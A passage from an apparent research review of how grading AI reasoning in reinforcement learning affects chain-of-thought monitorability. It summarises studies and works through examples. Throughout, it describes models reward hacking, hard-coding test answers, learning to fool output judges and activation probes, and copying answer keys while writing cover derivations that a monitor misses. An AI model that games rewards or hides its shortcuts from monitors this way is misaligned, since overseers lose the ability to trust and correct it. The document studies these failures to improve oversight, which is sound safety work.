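The rationale for step 3 is that a step found in many successful attempts is probably necessary, while one found in only a few is probably a detour or a harmless error.

The judge receives the text of the problem, the model's reasoning and the criteria, but not the image, since the criteria already contain what it needs to check. Its instructions allow an explanation to be implied but require every calculation to be written out, so a model can't satisfy it by jumping to the answer. The trained model wrote longer responses than one trained on outcomes alone. Advocates can argue that this helps monitoring, because OpenAI found that models that reason at greater length are easier to monitor. However,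 that finding may not apply to working that a model writes out for a grader.

AutoRubric reduced unsupported right answers to 2.0 percentage points, compared with 6.7 after outcome training. It also raised the share of problems with a right answer supported by the reasoning from 47.1% to 53.2%. With a judge that had no problem-specific criteria, that share was 49.4%, so most of the gain came from adding the criteria.

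However, the method could produce a rubric for only two thirds of the training problems, because the rest had too few successful attempts. Those include the problems the model nearly always failed, where partial credit would help most.

### Tying the reasoning score to success

Reasoning can read well and still be useless. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a second model use the reasoning. In its system, TraceLift, the model being trained is a planner that writes only the reasoning. A separate model, the executor, receives the problem and the plan and writes the program or the answer. The executor doesn't change during training, so any improvement has to come from better plans.

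The reward for a plan is

reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

The result is whether the executor's work passes the tests. Quality is a trained reward model's score from 0 to 1. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one. Han and colleagues estimate it from three tries with the plan and three without.

Suppose the executor succeeds once in three tries without a plan and every time with it, so the uplift is 0.67. A plan with a quality score of 0.9 then earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.80, and one with a score of 0.3 earns 0.60. If a plan makes no difference to the executor, the uplift is zero and the quality score doesn't affect the reward. If a plan lowers the success rate, the reward falls below 0.5, and a higher quality score lowers it further.

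The quality model reads only the problem and the plan, not the executor's answer, code or test results. To train it, Han and colleagues took 6,000 problems with good reasoning and made flawed copies of the reasoning by inserting small errors, such as a missing edge case or a slip in arithmetic. A judge model scored all the versions on a rubric, and the quality model learned to predict the scores and to rank the originals above the copies.

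Their comparison of different rewards is a warning against grading reasoning by its text alone. On programming tasks, training one planner on test results alone gave an average score of 52.3%. Adding the quality score without the uplift lowered it slightly, to 51.6%. Rewarding quality times uplift, without the test result, gave 52.7%, and the full formula did best, at 54.9%. The grader therefore helped only when its score depended on whether the plan worked.

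TraceLift is also the closest of these methods to what Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed, because the executor acts on what the planner wrote. To get the executor to hard-code the test answers, the planner would generally have to put that in the plan, where a monitor could find it. This protection is incomplete because the executor also reads the problem and can depart from the plan. The quality model might weaken it further. Han and colleagues remove hard-coded test answers from their examples of good reasoning, and their rubric for code marks down plans that give away the finished program. These rules are sensible for teaching a model to plan, but a quality model trained this way might also give a low score to a line that reveals cheating.

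*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties the reasoning score to success in a simpler way. Its models answer questions from document collections of about 128,000 tokens, and each question requires following a chain of facts from one Wikipedia article to the next. A model can answer such questions correctly by luck. In one example, a model correctly described a music producer as Moroccan-Swedish although it had confused two songs, "Love Game" and "Just Dance".

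Because Lin and colleagues built the questions themselves, they know which people, places and things the chain passes through. Their rubric score is the share of these names that appear in the model's response, divided by the highest share in the group of attempts. The reward is

r = (1 − α) × outcome + α × rubric, if the answer is right
r = 0, if it is wrong

They set α to 0.3. A response with the right answer earns 1 if it contains as many of the names as the best attempt, and 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 if it contains half as many. A response with a wrong answer earns 0, however many names it contains.

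A model can easily exploit a check for names by listing every name in the documents, so Lin and colleagues give the rubric reward only for right answers. When they gave it for wrong answers too, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, which was still higher than the 53.7 it reached with outcome rewards alone.

The damage seems to have come from groups in which every attempt was wrong. In those groups the outcomes tie, so the names alone decide which attempts the update favours. A wrong answer can't beat a right one, because it earns at most 0.3, even with rubric points, and a right answer earns at least 0.7.

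The same thing happens in groups where every attempt is right, and the rule doesn't affect those groups. This would matter if a developer reused the formula for a task where the model can cheat. Giving rubric points only to successful attempts protects against padding in failed ones, but a program that hard-codes the test answers passes the tests, so it counts as right and gets the rubric points too.

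Lin and colleagues are less clear about what their grader reads. They trained reasoning models, but they define the score only by the names that appear in "the response" and don't specify whether that includes the reasoning. If it doesn't, their rubric is an output-only grader that rewards showing the working. A developer worried about monitorability would need to know whether the reasoning was graded.

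### How much the grading helps

The table gives the average benchmark scores for the four methods. Each method has its own set of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and task | Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | Reasoning score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise rubrics, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 53.4 | 67.3 | 72.5 |
| Step-wise rubrics, mathematics | Qwen3-32B | 54.6 | 72.3 | 75.8 |
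| AutoRubric, problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.0 | 53.8 | 55.3 |
| TraceLift, programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| TraceLift, programming | Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| TraceLift, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| LongTraceRL, long documents | Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| LongTraceRL, long documents | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
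| LongTraceRL, long documents | Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

Adding a score for the reasoning helped in every row, usually by 1 to 5 points. Four groups with different methods and tasks all found an improvement, which is more convincing than any single figure. Some of the figures are weak evidence on their own. For example, Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run and ran three of their five benchmarks only once, so their gain of 0.9 points on the 8-billion-parameter model could easily be noise.

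The choice of training recipe can matter more than the grader. The outcome-only scores for step-wise rubrics in the table come from DAPO, an improved version of group relative policy optimization. With the original version, Qwen3-8B reached only 58.5. Switching to DAPO, with the same kind of outcome reward, therefore raised the score by about 9 points, while adding the step-wise rubric raised it by about 5. A developer who decides not to grade the reasoning gives up some performance, but may be able to recover part of it with a better training recipe.

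The models are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. The gain from step-wise rubrics was smaller on the larger model, but this doesn't establish a trend. We can't tell from these experiments how much a frontier developer would lose by not grading the reasoning.

### Correct reasoning and revealing reasoning

The main experiments in these four papers measure whether answers are right, whether steps are correct and whether the reasoning supports the answer. They don't test monitorability, which would mean giving the trained models' reasoning to a monitor and counting how much misbehaviour it caught.

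Xie and colleagues report that their step-wise rubrics raised the "Faithful Reasoning Rate" to 46.7%, from 34.5% with whole-response rubrics. The rate is the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps, so despite its name it doesn't measure faithfulness in the usual sense. The comparison is also tiny, at 14 of 30 attempts against 10 of 29.

The consistency check of Jia and colleagues comes closest to what a monitor needs. A monitor can't predict a model's behaviour from reasoning that points to a different answer, so a grader that reduces such mismatches removes one obstacle to monitoring. But a model can reason consistently and still hide misbehaviour. Suppose it finds the answer key to a mathematics problem among its files, copies the answer, and then writes out a textbook derivation that leads to it. The answer is right, every step is correct and the reasoning supports the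 conclusion, so the attempt would get full marks on all three measures. Yet the reasoning would not show a monitor that the model had used the answer key.

People would also endorse that derivation if they didn't know how the model got the answer. A reader's endorsement is evidence about the text, but the original argument for supervising the process holds only if the text and the process are the same thing.

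The type of reasoning also matters. Xie and colleagues ran their models with thinking mode off, so the graded steps were part of the visible response, and TraceLift's plans are written for another model to read. Because both kinds of reasoning already have a reader, grading them puts less candour at risk than grading reasoning that a model has learned to treat as private. Having judges score the safety of private reasoning is a more direct test of what happens when a grader reads it.

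Finally, the tasks gave the models little occasion to misbehave. A model that solves an equation or traces a chain of Wikipedia articles has little misbehaviour to conceal, so its reasoning contains few remarks that a grader could teach it to omit. For the same reason, these experiments provide no evidence that grading steps makes a model less monitorable. The four research groups that graded reasoning reported no concealment, but advocates can draw little from this because none of the groups had set up an experiment that could have found it.

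## How graders that see only outputs compare

Hiding the reasoning from graders stops them from rewarding how it reads, but the reasoning can still become uninformative for other reasons. A third view is that the accuracy of the reward matters as much as what the grader reads, because a grader that sees only outputs can still teach a model to misbehave in ways that its reasoning doesn't reveal.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes a similar position in its review of OpenAI's accidental grading. It thinks two other causes may well have done more harm than the small amount of grading that OpenAI found. One is training new models on text from older ones, which can pass on unmonitorable reasoning. The other is spillover, in which rewards that depend only on the output change the reasoning. Redwood therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping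 graders away from the reasoning. Its review does not measure either cause, so the case for this view depends on experiments.

### How an output reward changes the reasoning

Given a prompt q, a reasoning model writes its reasoning c and then an output o that depends on both. The probability of the whole attempt is

P(c, o | q) = P(c | q) × P(o | q, c)

The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine both factors. If the attempt has advantage A, the update shifts the weights in proportion to

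A × (∇ log P(c | q) + ∇ log P(o | q, c))

where ∇ stands for the direction that makes the text in question more likely. The first term is how training reaches reasoning that no grader reads. It favours reasoning that leads to well-scored outputs, whether or not it describes them honestly.

A developer could delete the first term and update the model only on its outputs. The reasoning could still change, because the second term alters weights that also produce the reasoning. For example, a model trained to give terse outputs might begin to reason tersely too.

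The second term can also lead a model to produce a new kind of output after the same reasoning as before. This isn't spillover, because the reasoning hasn't changed, but the reasoning now gives a monitor an outdated description of what the model does.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on how much a monitor can gain from the reasoning. Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Then

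0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; R | X))

I(Y; R | X) is the mutual information between the reasoning R and the misbehaviour Y, given the prompt X. When it is zero, reading the reasoning reveals nothing about the misbehaviour beyond what the prompt does. An output-only reward does nothing to keep it above zero.

### When the reward favours the wrong thing

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when the output reward is faulty. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward, which matches the instruction in the prompt, and a misspecified one, which favours something else. They trained one copy of a model on each reward, using the same prompts and no grader that read the reasoning, so the only difference was what the reward favoured in the output.

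| Task | The prompt asks for | The faulty reward favours | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the answer from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude | 0% | 98% |
| Coding | A program that passes every test | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 14% | 62% |

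The rates are averages over three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Yan and Hewitt trained each model three times with different random seeds. Across all tasks, the models trained on faulty rewards hacked in 87% of attempts, and the controls did so in 5%.

The monitor that flagged only 18% of these hacks read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. Yan and Hewitt calculated one g-mean² score for detecting that an attempt will hack and another for detecting that a model had trained on the faulty reward. These averaged 0.13 and 0.17, both below what a coin flip would score.

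The reasoning was unhelpful to the monitor for a different reason on each task. On the judging task, it rarely mentioned any preference for Gemini, and both scores were about 0.02. A stronger monitor did no better because there was so little to detect.

On the coding task, the results varied greatly between runs of the same model. Sometimes the reasoning contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for mistakes. In other runs, the two OpenAI models reduced their reasoning to phrases as short as "Output code". This is a clear case of spillover, because the reward depended only on the program.

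In the writing task, the trained models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the word limit, but it also listed many topics to cover, which steered the models towards overlong answers. When Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to the original, untrained models and let them write the answers, about 90% of the answers exceeded the limit, although overlong answers had been rare before training. Training had favoured reasoning that led to long answers, whether or not the reasoning said that it would.

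Anwar and colleagues would call this an information gap, because the monitor has the text but lacks information about how this model turns it into an output. Someone who had read many of the model's answers might learn that a long list of topics means an overlong answer. The stronger monitor caught more of these cases.

The coding scores may even be too high. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual correction for hacks that would have happened anyway gives only an upper limit on detection. The paper derives this for changes to the prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to a change of reward. In the earlier coding example, at least 78% of the hacks were due to the faulty reward. Suppose a monitor flagged 40% of all the hacks. If every flagged hack was due to the reward, the monitor caught about half of such hacks. If the flagged hacks included all the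 others, it caught less than a quarter. The two limits are equal when the control never hacks, so the writing and judging scores don't have this problem.

The prompts explicitly contradicted the faulty rewards, which would be unusual in practice. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the writing task without stating the word limit. The average scores fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19 and from 0.32 to 0.23, so the failure doesn't require an explicit contradiction.

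A more serious limitation is that these hacks take almost no thought. A model can acquire a habit of writing at length or preferring one company's answers without planning to. The experiment shows that a model can learn to hack without starting to write about it in its reasoning. It doesn't show that a model's reasoning can stop revealing a hack it once revealed, because the monitorability scores were low throughout training. A cheat that takes many steps to work out might still appear in the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues would expect.

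### Putting the reward into the prompt

The models in these experiments reasoned about what the prompt told them and learned what the reward favoured without discussing it. Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy based on this observation, which they call reward description training. The developer doesn't need to know in advance that the reward is faulty. The method works as follows:

1. During an ordinary training run, save the model's outputs and scores on 50 separate prompts every ten steps.
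2. Select the five prompts with the most varied scores. Give their outputs and scores to a language model, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Add each description to the untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train again from the start. Add the description to the prompt for half of the attempts in each group, but update the model as if the description had not been there.

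In the last step, attempts given the description tend to mention it in their reasoning and earn more reward. The update therefore makes the model more likely to mention what it is really rewarded for on ordinary prompts. In early trials, every attempt got the description, and nearly all of the reasoning mentioned it whether the attempt scored high or low, so the model had no contrast to learn from.

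The monitor caught 85% of the hacks after this training, compared with 18% before. The average score for detecting hacks rose by 24 points on a scale of 100, and the score for detecting the faulty reward rose by 42. The averages for each task, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Task | Detecting a hack, before | After | Detecting the faulty reward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
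| Judging | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The two results in the coding row are very different because of how Yan and Hewitt defined a hack. A program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack, since the faulty reward requires it to pass some tests. If the reasoning includes a plan to write a buggy program and the program then fails every test, the monitor's correct reading of the plan is counted as a false alarm.

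Other false alarms were real errors. On the judging task, the true reward, according to its description, favoured a tie regardless of answer quality. Models trained on that reward repeated this in their reasoning, and the monitor flagged them although they were doing what the developer wanted. The method also had little success with gpt-oss-120b on the writing task. That model hacked in only 45% of attempts after the new training, and the score for detecting hacks fell from 0.23 to 0.17.

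The training makes hacking more visible, but it reduced the overall rate only from 87% to 79%. The description may be more useful to a developer than the retrained model. According to one description, a response earns a high reward by exceeding the 1,351-word limit, and a developer who read that could correct the reward. The descriptions aren't always right, though. In the description for one model trained on the true coding reward, the grader judged programs by rough resemblance to a standard solution, when it actually ran tests.

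A developer could use this method without letting any grader read the reasoning. The reward always depends only on the output, and the language model that writes the descriptions works from outputs and scores.

### When the reward is accurate

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, suggest that correcting faulty rewards is only part of the solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, using a rule that checked each answer correctly to set the reward. They measured two properties of the model's reasoning before and after training.

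Causal importance is how much the reasoning affects the model's answer. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning short at each point and compared the probability of the final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. If the cuts make no difference, the model had settled on the answer before it started reasoning. Sufficiency is whether the reasoning leads a reader to a definite answer. A second model tries to work out the answer twice, first from the reasoning alone and then from the reasoning and the question together, and the reasoning passes if the two answers match.

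Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. An accurate reward therefore neither always damaged the reasoning nor reliably improved it. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Because the reasoning on those tasks no longer helped the model answer, the reward created no pressure to keep the reasoning accurate.

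Yu and colleagues then added one of the two measures to the reward, so a grader scored the reasoning. Both measures generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because the model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also tested a stricter version that removes such copies, and the improvement remained. Fu and colleagues rewarded models for explaining how something in the prompt had influenced them, using judges that read the reasoning, and monitorability generally improved. These results add to the evidence from Bakker and Anwar that grading the reasoning can help when the grader rewards informative reasoning.

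Xiong and colleagues found more favourable results for output rewards. They trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only, and monitorability mostly rose. In the first 300 steps, the average gain in g-mean² ranged from 0.06 with science problems to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from −0.04 to +0.09. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they are measured from the starting model to the best checkpoint of that period.

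These gains are compatible with the very low scores in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, because the two studies measured different things. Xiong and colleagues mostly placed a hint in the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. They attribute the gains mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint there. But when a model learns a hack from the reward, the prompt contains no hint to mention. Scores on monitorability tests that rely on hints could therefore rise during a training run in which the model is also learning hacks that its reasoning never mentions.

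### Output graders that models learn to fool

A developer who wants an accurate output reward can add a second grader that looks for reward hacking in the output and subtracts points when it finds any. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied how well this works. They trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, so the graders had no reasoning to read.

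Their main task was programming, with a loophole that let the model bypass the tests. The model discovered the loophole during training without encouragement. They based the penalty on either a judge model that read the response or a probe that read the model's internal activations. They ran each version ten times with different seeds.

Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model learned to produce the kinds of hacks that the judge and the probe tended to miss. Their accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training, because training changed the kind of response they assessed.

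Wong and colleagues also simulated graders to separate accuracy from exploitability. These graders had the correct answers but gave the wrong verdict at random in a fixed share of cases. Simulated graders with 70% or 90% accuracy performed at least as well as real graders of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern, so a model can't learn which hacks will get through.

The grader's accuracy still matters, because it determines whether hacking earns more points on average than honesty. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and the penalty was 3. With a 90% accurate simulated grader, a hack was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 for a correct one, which the model managed about 35% of the time. After allowing for false alarms, it was worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, more than the hack. With a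 70% accurate grader, hacking would be worth 1.4 and honesty 0.65, so a grader isn't safe just because its errors are random.

In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% as the model learned to fool it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. A developer who checks a trained model with a different judge could therefore miss much of what the first one missed.

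Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less of their accuracy during training. Easier problems also helped, because the model could earn more reward honestly. Without any penalty, all the runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on easy ones. On a biography-writing task where the hack was to invent facts, they combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for penalties and easier problems. This reduced the hacking rate by 86 percentage points compared with no penalty, while the best version with a probe reduced it by only 9 points.

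A grader with exploitable errors is an unintentionally misspecified reward. Yan and Hewitt's experiments suggest that a reasoning model that learned to exploit such errors might not mention the hack in its reasoning. This inference combines two separate studies, because Wong and colleagues' model wrote no reasoning.

### Comparing the two designs

Neither study trained a model with a grader that reads the reasoning, so neither can show how such graders compare with output-only ones. Both studies also differ from frontier training, which limits what they show about output-only graders. Wong and colleagues used one small model. Yan and Hewitt used larger ones but trained only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Their faulty rewards on the writing and coding tasks also gave nothing for doing what the prompt asked, so the model had to hack to earn any reward, whereas real rewards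 usually have loopholes alongside an honest way to succeed.

Anwar and colleagues included both designs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks: programming, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language. The output reward for each task had a flaw. When they trained with that reward alone, a monitor that read the reasoning became much less accurate on two of the three tasks. When they also rewarded reasoning that the monitor judged free of hacking, its accuracy fell further on all three, although hacking spread more slowly.

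The reasoning became less useful to the monitor under the extra pressure, but it didn't look worse. A judge rated its legibility as nearly perfect under both designs. The judge also scored its coverage, or how complete it appeared, on Emmons and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4. The extra pressure raised that score from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics.

They then kept the monitor's reward and added a mutual information reward like Bakker and Anwar's. The monitor stayed accurate on all three tasks, though less clearly so on the theorems, and the models hacked much less. In these experiments, an output-only grader worked better than one that penalised signs of hacking in the reasoning, but combining that penalty with a reward for informative reasoning worked better than either. The models were small, and the researchers had encouraged hacking on two of the tasks with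 examples or hints, so this ranking may not hold in frontier training. The comparison also doesn't cover process reward models or rubric graders, since the harmful grader was looking for misbehaviour.

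## When a grader that is not looking for misbehaviour still rewards silence about it

Most graders that read reasoning, unlike the monitor in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, are not meant to detect misbehaviour, and their developers may never have thought about cheating. One quantity determines whether such a grader rewards a model for hiding a cheat, and a developer can estimate it for any grader.

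### The pressure to omit

Take a task with a shortcut, such as hard-coding the test answers. Look only at the attempts that take the shortcut, and divide them into those whose reasoning mentions it and those whose reasoning doesn't. The pressure to omit is the difference between their average rewards:

δ = E[reward | shortcut taken, not mentioned] − E[reward | shortcut taken, mentioned]

E stands for the expected, or average, value. The previous section used δ for a different quantity, a gain in monitor accuracy. Here, if δ is positive, training favours silence about the shortcut. If it is negative, training favours mentioning the shortcut, and if it is zero, training favours neither.

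The formula does not include the grader's purpose. If an algebra checker and a misbehaviour monitor each deduct 0.3 for the same remark about the tests, they have the same δ and train the same habit.

Comparing the average scores of attempts that mention a shortcut and attempts that don't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a model that writes down its plan may hard-code more reliably, so the attempts that mention the plan would score higher even if the grader never received the reasoning. A cleaner test is to score the same attempt with and without the mention. An output-only grader then has a δ of zero, because the output hasn't changed.

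### A worked example

δ says how a model will describe a shortcut, but it doesn't say whether the model will take it. That depends on a second comparison, between the reward of an honest attempt and the reward of the shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for correct final answers lead models to guess and check instead of deriving an answer, and it suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome.

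This example tests that suggestion with invented numbers. A shortcut always passes the tests, and an honest attempt passes 30% of the time. A rubric gives 0 to reasoning that states the shortcut and 1 to all other reasoning. The rubric score makes up a share α = 0.3 of the reward, and the test result makes up the other 0.7. The developer can add the rubric score to every attempt or, as Lin and colleagues did, only to attempts that pass.

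| Reward | Silent shortcut | Stated shortcut | Honest attempt | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests miss the shortcut* | | | | |
| Outcome only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rubric added | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Rubric paid only on passes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| *Tests catch the shortcut* | | | | |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rubric added | 0.3 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Rubric paid only on passes | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

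The 0.51 comes from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the tests, plus 0.3 for the rubric, which an honest attempt always satisfies.

When the tests miss the shortcut, adding the rubric raises the honest attempt's reward by 0.21 and lowers the stated shortcut's by 0.3. But the silent shortcut still gets 1.0, which an honest attempt could match only by succeeding every time. Giving rubric credit only when the tests pass is slightly worse here, because δ stays at 0.3 and the honest attempt loses its 0.21 gain.

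When the tests catch the shortcut, rewarding only attempts that pass reduces δ to zero, because a failed attempt gets no reward whatever its reasoning contains. If the rubric score is simply added to the test score, δ is still 0.3. This does less damage than before, because the honest attempt now gets the highest reward and the shortcut should become rare, but the shortcuts that remain will tend to be silent.

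Real tests catch some shortcuts but not all. If they catch a fraction c, δ is 0.3 when the rubric score is always added and 0.3 × (1 − c) when it counts only if the tests pass. In the second case, tests that catch nine shortcuts in ten would reduce δ to 0.03. Counting the rubric score only on passes therefore removes the pressure to omit a shortcut from the reasoning only to the extent that the tests catch shortcuts.

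An honest attempt gets a higher reward than a silent shortcut once c exceeds 70%. This threshold is the same for all three rewards because the rubric gives honest attempts and silent shortcuts the same score, and only scores stated shortcuts differently.

Training also discourages disclosure more strongly as silent shortcuts become more common in the group. Suppose the tests miss a shortcut, and a group of eight attempts includes three that take it silently, three that take it and say so, and two honest failures. With outcome rewards alone, every attempt that takes the shortcut has an advantage of +0.25. With the rubric added, the silent ones have +0.29, the stated ones −0.01 and the honest failures −0.41, so the update hardly discourages mentioning the shortcut. But if later groups contain six silent shortcuts, one stated one and one honest failure, the average reward rises to 0.875 and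 the stated shortcut's advantage falls to −0.18.

### An ordinary reward model

The rubric in the example penalises disclosure because its inventor wrote it to. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a reward model not built as a monitor also penalises disclosure. They used a general-purpose reward model with 27 billion parameters, trained on human preferences of many kinds.

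Each prompt contained a multiple-choice algebra problem and a "math book" that included the solution. For each of 200 problems, Ferreira and colleagues had a language model write three responses: a wrong answer, a right answer that acknowledged using the book, and a right answer that didn't. When the prompt told the model not to use the solutions, the reward model scored right answers lower if they acknowledged using the book. Without that instruction, right answers scored highly with or without the acknowledgement.

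So the same grader had a positive δ for one prompt and a δ near zero for another. Its behaviour was reasonable, since a human rater would also mark down a student who admitted breaking the rules, and couldn't mark down one who broke them without saying so. Developers often tell models not to hard-code answers or edit tests. This instruction is sensible, but it can cause any grader that reads both the prompt and the reasoning to put pressure on the model to leave violations out of its reasoning.

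Ferreira and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the preferences of two reward models, each of which picked the best and worst of ten responses to every prompt. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention relying on the cue, even though the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was in the prompt. On the algebra problems, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 24.8% to 25.7% with one reward model and to 27.2% with the other. In a second task, where the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions, the larger reward model raised the share from 13.7% to 20.8%, and the smaller one left it about the same, at 13.2%. When they instead took the majority answer of 16 samples, the larger one raised the share from 14.1% to 25.0% and the smaller one lowered it to 9.8%.

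The same developer trained both reward models for the same purpose on the same mix of data, so the type of grader would not have shown which one would do harm. The results don't isolate δ, though, because the reward models may also have differed in how highly they scored stereotyped answers. And on the algebra problems, the model rarely acknowledged using the book to begin with. In one test it did so in only 2.7% of its responses, and using the larger reward model to pick the best of 16 responses lowered that to 1.7%. The scoring test is therefore better evidence about the pressure than the training runs are about its effect. The models also wrote their reasoning as part of the visible response, so these experiments don't cover reasoning that a model treats as private.

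### From word counts to judges

The deletion test gives a first estimate of δ for the common kinds of grader.

| Grader | Effect of adding a mention | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only check | None | Zero |
| Language-consistency reward | Almost none, if the mention is in the intended language | Near zero |
| Coverage rubric | None, because it counts only expected items | Near zero |
| Length penalty | A small charge for each extra word | Small and positive |
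| Step-correctness model | Depends on how it scores the remark and combines the steps | Either sign |
| Holistic judge | Depends on the judge and the prompt | Either sign |

**Language consistency.** DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of words in the intended language. If that language is English and 190 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 95%. Adding a 15-word English remark about the tests raises it to 205 out of 215, or 95.3%, so δ is very slightly negative. If the remark is in Chinese, the reward falls to 88.4%, and the model can recover the loss by translating the remark or dropping it. Translation would help a reader, and the reward doesn't favour dropping the remark over translating it.

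The rubric of Lin and colleagues counts how many expected names a response contains, so deleting an admission that the model copied the answer from a file doesn't change the score. However, a model that copies the answer doesn't need to follow the eight-step chain of facts behind each question. If a response admits the copying and stops after naming one of eight expected items, it scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/8 = 0.74, assuming that another attempt in the group names all eight. A response that copies the answer and then recites the whole chain scores 1.0, whether or not it admits the copying. The rubric therefore rewards the model for presenting reasoning it didn't need, but not for hiding the copying. A monitor could still catch the copying if the response kept the admission, but the extra text would make the admission easier to miss.

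**Step correctness.** A process reward model has to give the remark "the tests check only three inputs" some score. The remark is true, so a model trained on human judgements of correctness might score it as a good step, or as a neutral one because it doesn't advance the solution. The method for combining the scores then matters as much as the scores themselves. Suppose three ordinary steps score 0.9 each and the remark scores 0.5:

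- If the reward is the average of the steps, the remark lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, so δ is +0.1.
- If the reward is the lowest score of any step, the remark lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5, so δ is +0.4.
- If the reward is the sum, the remark raises it from 2.7 to 3.2, so δ is −0.5.

The source of the step labels matters too. Instead of using human labellers, some developers have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. A step that reads "the answer key gives 42" would score highly, because nearly every continuation from it would reach the right answer. δ would then be negative, and the model would learn to write the shortcut down. It would also learn to take the shortcut, since the same score rewards both.

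The deletion test doesn't check whether a grader rewards a model for replacing the remark with something else, such as a textbook derivation of an answer that it copied. This matters a lot for step graders, because a bare answer has no steps to reward and an invented derivation does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fabricated reasoning of this kind persists even when graders supervise each step. To find this pressure, the developer needs a second test that replaces the mention with a plausible derivation, which a step-correctness model could fail badly even if it passed the deletion test.

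**Holistic judges** are the hardest to predict because nobody has written down what they reward. Their preferences can penalise disclosure by accident. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that judge models heavily penalised phrases expressing doubt, even though the phrases left the content unchanged. In one comparison, a judge preferred the stronger of two models 58.6% of the time when neither expressed doubt, but only 22.8% of the time when phrases of doubt were added to the stronger model's answers. Models often express similar doubt when they admit to a shortcut ("I'm not sure how to do this in general, so I'll match the tests"), so a judge that isn't checking for cheating could still mark the admission down for sounding unsure. The judges in that study are old, and newer ones may penalise doubt less, but a developer can check this with a few hundred pairs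 of answers that differ only in whether they express doubt.

### Length penalties

Length penalties deserve separate treatment because their δ is usually tiny and they can still leave a monitor with little to read.

The pressure to omit equals the length of the mention times the price of each token. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tests a penalty of 0.5 × length / maximum length. If the maximum were 2,000 tokens, a 20-token remark would cost 0.005. The standard penalty in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) usually costs nothing at all. For a response of length l, a maximum length L and a buffer of width B, it is

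P(l) = ((L − B) − l) / B, if l is between L − B and L
P(l) = 0, if l is shorter

With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a buffer of 2,000, a remark adds no length penalty in a response of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond that, every 20 extra tokens increase the penalty by 0.01, before the training program multiplies the penalty by its weight.

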